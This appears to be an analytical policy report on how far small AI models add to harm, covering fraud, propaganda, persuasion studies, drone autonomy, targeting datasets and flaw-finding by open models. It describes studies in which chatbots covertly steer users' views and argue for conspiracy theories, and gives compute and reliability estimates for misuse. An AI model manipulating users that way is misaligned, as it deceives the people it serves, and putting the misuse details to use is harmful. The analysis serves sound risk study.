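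The sum also leaves out things that push in opposite directions. It gives defenders no benefit from AI, although the same models can find and fix flaws or filter phishing. It also counts only the extra attempts. If existing phishers used the AI too, and their success rate rose to the same 12%, the full formula would give

(96 million × 12% − 80 million × 10%) × $10,000 = $35.2 billion

for that pathway alone, instead of $19.2 billion.

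A model that could not complete the simulated attack at all would still add an estimated $49.9 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the total for Mythos Preview. Almost all of this comes from phishing, email fraud and other crimes that need little skill. The estimate assumes that AI increases such crimes by 10 to 20%, and no benchmark or crime statistic went into that assumption. The result therefore isn't strong evidence for the claim about modest AI, but it is a reason to measure the effect of AI on ordinary cybercrime.

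The threshold they finally proposed would require a developer to add safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The budget matters because models do better when they can use more tokens. They could not set a threshold for biology, because no test covers the whole path to an attack and also meets their other conditions.

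### When the baseline moves

A baseline is valid only for a particular date. Suppose 5% of novices could do some harmful task with the tools of 2021, 15% can do it with today's search engines and free models, and 18% can do it with a newly released model. The new model's uplift is 3 percentage points over today's tools and 13 over those of 2021. Both figures are correct, but researchers running a trial this year could easily report the smaller one and leave the impression that AI hardly matters, when AI may be the reason the baseline rose.

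If the control group in an uplift trial can use small free models, the trial measures what a better model adds to modest AI. To measure what modest AI itself adds, researchers need a control group without it, and such groups are getting harder to assemble. Changes in defences also make estimates outdated. Better spam filters, for example, would lower the success rate of phishing with and without AI, so an old estimate of uplift can be too high as well as too low.

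*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the misuse risk they add beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already create. In its six-step framework, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. The paper applies this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six incomplete. It concludes that those six had not shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

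They reached different conclusions in the two cases they examined. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They stated that this judgement assumed defenders would keep their advantage.

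They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill make them of anyone, on a laptop or even a phone. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. This is one of the clearest cases of modest AI and ordinary hardware causing serious harm, although it is far from the military and terrorist uses that export controls were written for.

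Marginal risk has become a standard idea, but few people measure it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. A comparison at release can also miss risk that appears later, when users retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

A deeper objection is that small margins add up. Suppose each of 20 releases raises the chance of some attack by 5% over the release before. Every developer can truthfully call the added risk small, yet the chance ends up 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as high as at the start. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility, which is serious because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI uses one in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is based on how much a model helps novices compared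 with the tools of 2021.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it counts harm against the latest model even when withholding that model would not prevent it. The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer considering one release should ask what that release would add to what people can already get. A government considering a rule for all future releases should ask what those releases would add in total, and compare that with what would still be available under the rule, including older models people have already downloaded and new ones from countries that don't adopt the rule.

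## Fraud, impersonation and propaganda on consumer computers

Online fraud, impersonation and propaganda do harm through many small acts that require no equipment beyond a computer. They are therefore the simplest test of whether modest AI, which here means models small enough to run on consumer hardware, can enable serious harm. Such models can produce the text, pictures and speech that these campaigns use. It is less clear how much harm they add, because swindlers and propagandists were already succeeding before generative AI existed.

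### The computing power behind a campaign

In the RAND paper on low-compute AI, Puri compared open models by their average scores on six tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. That size fell tenfold for an average of 35%, but the best model in the data averaged only 52%. The data seem to date from spring 2025, so small models now do better. Puri concedes that tuning to the tests may have inflated the scores.

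Puri used four actual cases to set a realistic scale for misuse. In 2015 fraudsters posing as employees took more than $46 million from Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment. Around the Brexit vote, 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 divisive messages. DeepNude, a program released in 2019, turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The fourth case was voice-cloning fraud, in which the victim hears what sounds like a friend or relative in trouble.

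Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, imagery and audio, measured the work of generating one piece on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and divided the total by the time available:

required speed = (number of pieces × operations per piece) ÷ time.

Puri repeated the calculation many times with different volumes and model sizes, then widened the resulting ranges tenfold at each end. For every campaign, a single V100 or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop could cover a large part of the range. Neither chip was under export control. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover the top of every range.

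Generating text takes especially little compute. At the top of Puri's range, before the widening, the propaganda campaign consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each from a model with 30 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the campaign takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A gaming card sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under two hours.

According to Puri, five ordinary jobs take more computing than any of the campaigns. The jobs vary widely in size, and include a day of transcription for a 20-seat call centre, a day of phishing detection for an organisation of 1,000 people, and one training run of a recommendation system.

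The paper's own numbers don't support so strong a claim. Puri puts the call centre at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations and the phishing detection at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, but the smallest version of the propaganda campaign, 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a model with 2 billion parameters, takes 10¹⁶. The phishing-detection estimate also contains an arithmetic error. A thousand employees each receiving 100 emails of 100 tokens makes 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 Puri gives. Correcting this raises the job to about 10¹⁶ operations, level with the smallest propaganda campaign and far below the largest. Only the recommendation system, at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, clearly exceeds the campaign's whole range. The numbers do support the weaker claim that harmful and ordinary work need overlapping amounts of computing, which is enough to be a problem for a legal threshold based on computing power.

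All these estimates concern the cost of producing content. Puri didn't count victims or losses, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for such campaigns. The phishing estimate also assumes that the fraudster already has access to the company's email accounts, which may well be the harder part. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts predate today's language models, so they belong to the baseline of what people could do without such models.

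DeepNude is different because a small image model produced the harmful content itself. People downloaded the program more than 95,000 times in its first week. There is also direct evidence that small models can produce convincing pictures and voices. Puri cites one experiment in which people recognised fake faces about 60% of the time, little better than guessing, and another with much the same result for synthetic speech. The face model had under a billion parameters, and some of the speech models had under 10 million.

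### Persuasion by small and large models

Most of the evidence on text comes from studies of political persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 24 language models of very different sizes to write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so extra size seems to add little once a model can do both. Puri cites the published version for the finding that models with as few as 7 billion parameters persuaded as well as many larger ones.

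Model size matters more in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. An open model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 6 points, roughly half as much as the best model tested. Extra training for persuasion raised its effect to about 9 points, matching a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

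The gain in that last result came from a second model, which chose the small model's replies from a set of candidates. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with participants. The result therefore doesn't quite prove that a laptop is enough, and a propagandist with only a home computer would have achieved nearer 6 points than 9.

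Frontier models have since improved. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when it had to reply at human speed and length, so its advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that frontier models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Neither study shows that a small model would do as well.

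Models can also argue for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), several frontier models were able to raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened the false arguments, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make them. These safeguards depend on whoever operates the model, and propagandists can operate an open-weight model themselves on a private machine.

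In all these experiments, the researchers recruited people to read a message or hold a conversation. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

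Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a specific basic-income proposal by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was smaller partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics, four in ten participants in the covert group never saw it mentioned.

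Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. On the researchers' three-question scale, the open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18,

but it was 0.034. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. Participants also noticed something. They rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

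Velez and colleagues studied what a company could do with its own popular chatbot, and neither of the models they used was small. A propagandist at home has a harder task because they have no existing users to influence. They could post on social media or start conversations with strangers, but the experiment didn't test those routes. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. Such evidence would be hard to get because real propaganda campaigns don't have control groups, but its absence is still a reason to doubt that the effects are as strong outside the laboratory.

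In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Fraud depends on manipulation, but most of the political experiments measure something closer to persuasion. A swindler may also make a good living by swaying one person in 10,000, a rate at which a propagandist would achieve almost nothing.

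### What the fraud figures can attribute to AI

The newest official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), this is the first edition with a section on AI. In 2025 the centre received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. About 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses had a link to AI:

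| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses ($ million) | All losses ($ million) | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 632 | 8,649 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 30 | 3,047 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 19 | 2,135 | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 19 | 929 | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 3 | 122 | 2.4% |
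| All complaints | 22,364 | 893 | 20,877 | 4.3% |

"AI-related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. The label misses any AI that the victim didn't notice, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. It could also include cases where AI wasn't used to deceive the victim, such as a fake investment in an AI company. The figures also don't distinguish small models on private machines from large hosted ones, so even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not show how much modest AI contributed.

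The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 in complaints overall. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, where victims lose the most, made up a much larger share of the complaints that mentioned AI. Among investment frauds alone, the average was about $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $118,000 overall. In romance scams, complaints that mentioned AI involved smaller losses than the average.

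The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, so any trend has to come from total reported losses, which show no surge that only AI could explain. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. They had doubled again by 2025, but at a slower rate of about 27% a year. Losses therefore grew faster before chatbots became popular, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, relies on convincing text more than most frauds do, yet its losses hardly changed, from $2.9 billion in 2023 to just over $3.0 billion in 2025. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier growth, and better defences may since have offset some of the help that AI gave fraudsters.

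Cryptocurrency investment scams, the most costly type of fraud, took $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. These organisations already have cheap labour to write their messages, so they can operate on a large scale without AI. AI lets them hold more conversations at once, but a lone swindler probably gains more from it.

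Money is a poor measure of the harm from sexual extortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025 and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It doesn't report how many involved AI, so these figures can neither confirm nor rule out Puri's claim that generative models are to blame for a growing crisis. In the cases the FBI describes as most common, the offender poses as a friend or romantic interest and obtains real pictures, which doesn't require AI. With fake images, offenders can also extort people who never sent anyone a picture.

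### Substantial uplift and serious harm

Fake intimate images are the clearest case for both the second and the third premise, as Kapoor and colleagues' judgement of marginal risk suggested. DeepNude needed only a small model and ordinary hardware, and the victims can suffer badly without losing any money.

Voice cloning probably gives criminals substantial uplift, since few could imitate a stranger's relative before. The recorded harm is still modest. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million in 2025 to scams in which a loved one seemed to be in distress, though people who never suspected a cloned voice would not have mentioned one.

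Written fraud is harder to judge. Small models make messages cheaper, and because expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as their success rate, a slight advantage per message could add up. If AI were responsible for 1% of the losses reported to the FBI, that would be $209 million a year, but nobody has measured the share. The true amount could be higher or lower than the $893 million in AI-related losses, because some of those frauds would have happened anyway and other victims never noticed the AI. The third premise is therefore plausible for written fraud, but the second still lacks a comparison of fraudsters with and without small models.

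The case is weakest for propaganda. A home computer can generate more posts than the Brexit accounts did, and small models write fairly persuasive ones. But propagandists could already produce posts in bulk, and making text easier to produce does little to win people's attention.

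## Commercial drones and small image-recognition models

Drone attacks are a better test than fraud or propaganda of the claim that modest AI becomes dangerous in combination with commercial hardware. Fraud and propaganda need only a computer, while a drone attack also requires someone to buy a drone, fly it and get it past any defences. The AI involved consists mostly of image-recognition models with millions of parameters, not billions, which run on a small processor inside the drone and can only pick out objects in a camera picture.

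Armed drones do serious harm, but it is unclear how much an image-recognition model adds to what a human pilot could do with the same drone.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, delegates to a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva watched a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill a chosen person. Unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. The computer scientist Stuart Russell started the project to show where autonomous weapons might lead.

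Russell's argument is mainly about numbers. In an essay on the campaign for a ban, Russell (2022) defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks its own targets once someone has switched it on. With piloted drones, the number of pilots limits the size of an attack:

drones attacking at once ≤ pilots × drones per pilot.

Autonomy removes this limit, so the size of an attack depends only on how many drones someone can get. Russell concludes that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction. The AI also wouldn't have to be as reliable as a self-driving car's, because by Russell's account an army would be satisfied with a weapon that works 80% of the time.

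Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied in December 2017. In the passages quoted by Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Scharre agrees that the technology exists but says the film depends on four assumptions:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defences exist against them;
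- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful", and pointed out that the US government was already working on several ways to stop small drones. But Scharre also thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already too widespread to stop.

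Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. According to extracts in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, they argued that small antipersonnel drones were already in mass production and that an arms race would make them smaller and much cheaper. They put the Islamic State's 2015 budget at $2 billion, probably enough to buy millions of autonomous micro-drones on a black market. They also doubted that defences would arrive in time. They wrote that Britain's countermeasures against German bombers were at most 1.5% effective by the end of the Blitz, despite its strong motive to stop them. They expected autonomy to favour terrorists over states, because a state can already send thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, while a small group can reach that scale only with weapons that need no crew.

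In his final reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre noted that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react. He predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

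### How the assumptions have fared

Drones are now mass-produced, but most of these are piloted. In the best survey of the subject, published in West Point's CTC Sentinel, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025) report that by March 2024 Ukraine was acquiring at least 50,000 first-person-view drones a month for a few hundred dollars each. A pilot steers these drones by live video. Russell and colleagues guessed that $2 billion would buy millions of drones, which implies a price of $1,000 or less each, so they were about right on cost. But Ukraine's drones need pilots, and Ukraine uses them against an invading army. The film's weapon, a self-guided drone that governments build in huge numbers to kill individuals, is not publicly known to exist in such quantities.

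Both sides were partly right about defences. In November 2024 Russia launched 188 long-range drones at Ukraine in one night. Ukrainian forces shot down or jammed 76 and diverted 95 by feeding them false satellite positions, so 17, or 9%, got through. That is far better than the Blitz figure, but it took a national air defence system on a war footing. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a report for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, describes much weaker domestic defences. Each counter-drone system covers a small area, no system handles every kind of drone, and there are too many possible civilian targets to protect them all.

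Some governments supplied such weapons to violent groups, so Scharre was too confident that governments would keep them away from those groups. Iran gave the Houthis in Yemen designs, training and technical help. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage also cite reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent about 150 drones and about 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. The sending of operators suggests that skilled people were still important to using the drones.

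Some groups can also coordinate large attacks. According to Paterson and Khalil, Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones on 7 October 2023, alongside rockets and fighters on the ground. Solano (2026) reports in *Drone Terror Rising* that armed drones played a key role in Nigeria in October 2025, when Islamic State West Africa Province attacked the army in four places at once. But both groups have many fighters, and a hundred drones is far fewer than the millions that Russell and colleagues had in mind.

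The evidence so far favours Scharre on the one effect unique to AI, which is removing the limit that the number of pilots puts on an attack. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage found that even in Ukraine, people still piloted the vast majority of drones and coordinated them by hand. There were no true swarms, in which drones adjust to one another without human direction. One Ukrainian company's software let a single operator control up to seven drones, a large improvement for an army short of pilots, but the size of an attack would still depend on the number of operators. This finding dates from March 2025 and may not hold for long, since some observers expected swarms as early as that year.

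### Violent groups and lone plotters

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage argue that terrorist use of drones changes in bursts. From the 1990s to 2014, groups mostly experimented, and only those with state backing, such as Hezbollah, made much progress. Between 2014 and 2018 the Islamic State armed commercial drones in large numbers. Other groups copied its methods, and apart from the Houthis' long-range drones, little has changed since. They predict that the war in Ukraine will set off another burst.

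Their framework for this prediction tracks three capabilities: scale, speed and range. Speed includes how fast an operator can decide as well as how fast the drone flies. Falling costs and greater ease of use make all three easier to obtain. They then assess how far each change raises an attack's likely impact and its power to surprise. AI contributes mainly to faster decisions and ease of use, and most of the other changes would happen without it. The framework organises the problem well, but it doesn't measure how much any of these changes adds.

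The Islamic State's burst of drone attacks is useful evidence of how much harm commercial drones can do without AI. The group bought the drones through front companies, put one of its committees in charge of the programme and experimented in territory it controlled. Human pilots flew the drones, so cheap hardware and good organisation were enough to make the group much more dangerous.

Attacks and plots away from battlefields can be counted, at least roughly. Paterson and Khalil describe 12 specific cases, from a Japanese cult's interest in a remote-controlled helicopter in the 1990s to arrests in Australia in November 2025. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, a survey for the Jamestown Foundation, describes eight, three of which are also on the Lowy list. That makes 17 different cases:

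| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No attack described, usually because police made arrests first | 12 |
| Drones attacked a political leader, who survived | 2 |
| A gunman used a drone for reconnaissance | 2 |
| Outcome not stated | 1 |

Neither report mentions AI in any of the 17, beyond whatever flight software the drones came with. Two of the four attacks with a known outcome used drones as weapons, against Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021, and both failed to kill their target. In the other two, the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019 and an attempt on Donald Trump's life in 2024, the attackers did the harm with guns.

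These 17 cases are a small and uneven sample. Foiled plots are probably overrepresented because police announce arrests, and brief accounts may omit AI that the plotters used. Eleven of the cases date from 2023 or later, which fits Paterson and Khalil's statement that plots have increased sharply, but recent cases are also easier to find. Still, if AI were already important to lone attackers, it would probably appear in at least one case.

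Both reports give reasons for the pattern. Dass notes that commercial drones have limited lethality and may cause more panic than physical damage. Paterson and Khalil say that AI can reduce the skill an operator needs by helping with navigation and object recognition. But building autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it. Of the technologies that could help extremists modify drones, Paterson and Khalil single out 3D printing, not AI, for its own policy response.

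Officials and experts have nevertheless become more worried about the combination of drones and AI. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported their warnings around the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. In the same month, the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing think tank, called malicious drones "a clear and present danger". The forum's report cited about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month in New York City, according to *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (SmarterArticles, 2026). That figure is not evidence about the use of AI, and it probably includes many flights by hobbyists, since the city forbids most take-offs and landings.

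The newest evidence is less reassuring. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. But this may not involve drones, since AI can also help fighters with tasks such as planning or translation, and use alone doesn't show that AI made the group more capable. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to mainly affect propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, and doesn't expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

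### Small models at war

The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence that small models can matter. Gupta and Reddie's main example is the Ukrainian forces' large-scale use of tiny models on modest processors, which is consistent with Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage's account. By late 2024, thousands of drones were reportedly flying themselves into targets without direct human control. One Ukrainian drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. A separate system, which searches video from drones and fixed cameras, was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) describes AI-guided drones as now deployed and tested in real wars.

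These numbers show use on a large scale, but they don't measure uplift. A count of detections doesn't show how many were correct, or how many a human observer would have made anyway. And "thousands" of self-guided drones is a small number compared with the 50,000 piloted ones the country acquires every month.

How much the AI adds depends heavily on the conditions. Both armies jam radio signals, and one important use of onboard AI is to let a drone continue when its pilot loses contact. Suppose the link holds with probability L, a pilot with a working link hits the target with probability P, and the model hits it with probability A when the link fails. Then

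success without AI = L × P,

success with AI = L × P + (1 − L) × A,

and the AI's contribution is (1 − L) × A. To invent some numbers, let A be 50%. If jamming is so heavy that the link holds only 30% of the time, the AI adds 35 percentage points. If the link holds 95% of the time, it adds 2.5. The same model on the same drone is then 14 times as valuable in the first setting as in the second. The sum leaves out other help, such as spotting the target in the first place, but it shows why success at the front may greatly overstate what AI would add in a city at peace. It also shows that the baseline could move. Governments are giving police more power to stop drones, as the United States did in December 2025, and if that leads to more jamming, AI would become more useful to an attacker.

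Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite investigations that found American commercial processors in the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. The processors included an Nvidia module for running AI and a chip from Xilinx, and Russia used them to recognise and follow targets in the last phase of an attack. This is good evidence that militarily useful AI can run on small commercial processors, but weaker evidence of what terrorists could do, since Russia has an arms industry and a state's means of buying parts abroad.

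### A dataset of warships

The Zhousidun dataset shows that training data can matter more than the model or the processor. Its name, Chinese for "Zeus's shield", refers to Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships. Researchers at Berkeley found the dataset on a public website in August 2023. It contains 608 pictures, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around radars and missile launchers. Academic ship-detection work usually marks the whole ship, often for civilian purposes such as catching illegal fishing, so labels this specific suggested a military interest.

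To find out how useful such data could be, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a widely used open-source model on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the other 51. The model's mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms, was 0.926. That appears high, but the test pictures came from the same kinds of internet sources as the training pictures.

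The researchers then built a computer simulation of a destroyer at sea and tested the model on views like those from a small drone or a satellite. The score fell to 0.45. When the model marked something as a radar or launcher, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 26% of the radars and launchers. On the satellite-like views it found 18%. Gupta and colleagues thought it unlikely that any military would use a model this poor, but they considered it a good starting point for anyone with better pictures.

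The dataset's purpose is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues believed that it came from ShanghaiTech University and that someone had published it by accident, but they couldn't tell whether its maker was a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers. Gupta and Reddie, who both worked on the original paper, later cited Zhousidun with more confidence as data for a model "designed to identify and target" parts of warships. The original paper supports the more limited conclusion that nearly anyone can train a specialised military model cheaply, though it may work badly outside the laboratory.

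### What a small group lacks

Small groups can download the same open-source models as armies, but they would still need the organisation that makes those models work in a weapon. Ukraine has a network of workshops producing drones, a $2 billion procurement budget for 2024 and foreign partners who help to pay. It also has a steady supply of footage of the equipment it wants to recognise. A group with different targets would have to collect and label its own pictures, unless an existing model already recognised those targets. Lack of data is therefore a bigger obstacle for specialised military targets than for common objects.

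Testing is probably the hardest part to copy. By one estimate Ukraine loses 10,000 drones a month, and each failure can teach engineers something. A small group might manage a handful of trials. If a system works in all five of its tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, since

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05,

which means that a system this unreliable would pass all five tests about one time in 20. Each trial also costs money and risks attracting attention, and a group that controls no territory has few places to hold one.

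These obstacles are not permanent. General-purpose models have become much better at programming, so the coding skill that Paterson and Khalil list as a requirement may soon matter less, although attackers would still need a place to test. States can also pass on finished systems, as they have done with piloted drones, and a group that received one would need far less expertise. Ukraine's success thus supports the second premise for armies and perhaps for state-backed groups. It raises the same possibility for a lone attacker or a small cell, but the record of plots doesn't yet support it.

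### Surveillance and targeting

A drone that can fly itself still needs a target. *Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), argues that AI's role in choosing targets has received too little attention because policymakers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That focus led them to propose compute thresholds and limits on the release of model weights. Neither measure would do much to limit the military use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which already affects whether civilians live or die.

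Khlaaf and colleagues argue that widely available commercial models could help adversaries build lists of targets. In their account, companies train these models on huge amounts of data that include personal information, the kind a military or hostile government needs to identify and follow people, and nobody can reliably remove it from a trained model or prevent others from extracting it. The researchers therefore want limits on the personal data that goes into commercial models, and suggest that militaries may have to keep their own systems separate from those models.

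The leading examples given by Khlaaf and colleagues are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza and that they link to a large number of civilian deaths. These examples strongly support the point that targeting systems can do grave harm whatever their training compute, but give less support to the claim about commercial models. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, none of the three is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, and Israel is a state with extensive intelligence on Gaza's population.

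A closer fit is a case they cite in which someone combined a commercial face-recognition service with a language model to work out strangers' names, jobs and other personal details. The user needed no military data and did no frontier-scale training. This single demonstration doesn't show how often stalkers or attackers succeed this way, but it points to a use of AI that studies of drone autonomy miss. Without AI, hardly anyone could pick an unknown face out of a crowd and learn who it belongs to, whereas a person can steer a drone fairly easily.

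## Finding software flaws with small open models

Looking for security flaws in software requires none of the equipment, practice or test space that a drone attack does, because the code of many important programs is public and a language model can read it on an ordinary computer. If modest AI can do any harmful job from start to finish, this is a likely one. Finding a flaw means picking out the few suspicious passages among millions of lines, recognising what is wrong with them and discarding the false alarms. An attacker then has to turn a real flaw into a working attack. A model can be good at one of these steps and useless at another, and much of the dispute about small models and hacking comes from mistaking success at one step for success at the whole job.

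### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access only to selected organisations, for use in repairing important software. Within days, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reported that much cheaper models could recognise some of the same flaws. Fort founded AISLE, a security firm that sells a competing system built on models from several companies, so it had a commercial interest in showing that Mythos is unnecessary.

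Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and asked other models to assess it. The main flaw was a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, a free operating system. All eight models detected it from a single question, without tools. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token.

A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran it on six models, three times on the flawed code and three times on the repaired code. The table's last column shows results from a separate test on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

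| Model | Parameters (billions) | Flawed code: correct runs | Repaired code: correct runs | Full logic of the subtler flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | no |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | no |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | no |
| Kimi K2 | not listed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | in part |
| Codestral 2508 | not listed | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | no |

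The models judged the flawed code correctly in all 18 runs, but the repaired code in only 6 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b called both versions flawed every time, so its answers didn't help tell them apart. Fort concedes that the wording of the question probably pushed the models towards reporting a flaw.

False alarms do more damage the rarer real flaws are. Suppose that one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that a model flags every flawed function along with two-thirds of the sound ones, as these six models did on average. For each real flaw it would then raise

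999 × 2/3 = 666 false alarms.

The false alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on repaired code, which is unusually hard to judge because it closely resembles the flawed original. But even a 5% rate would mean about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

Only GPT-OSS-120b passed all three tests. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what the RTX 5090 gaming card has, although some expensive desktop computers can hold it. None of the tested open models that would fit on the card worked out the subtler flaw, and Qwen3 32B labeled that code secure.

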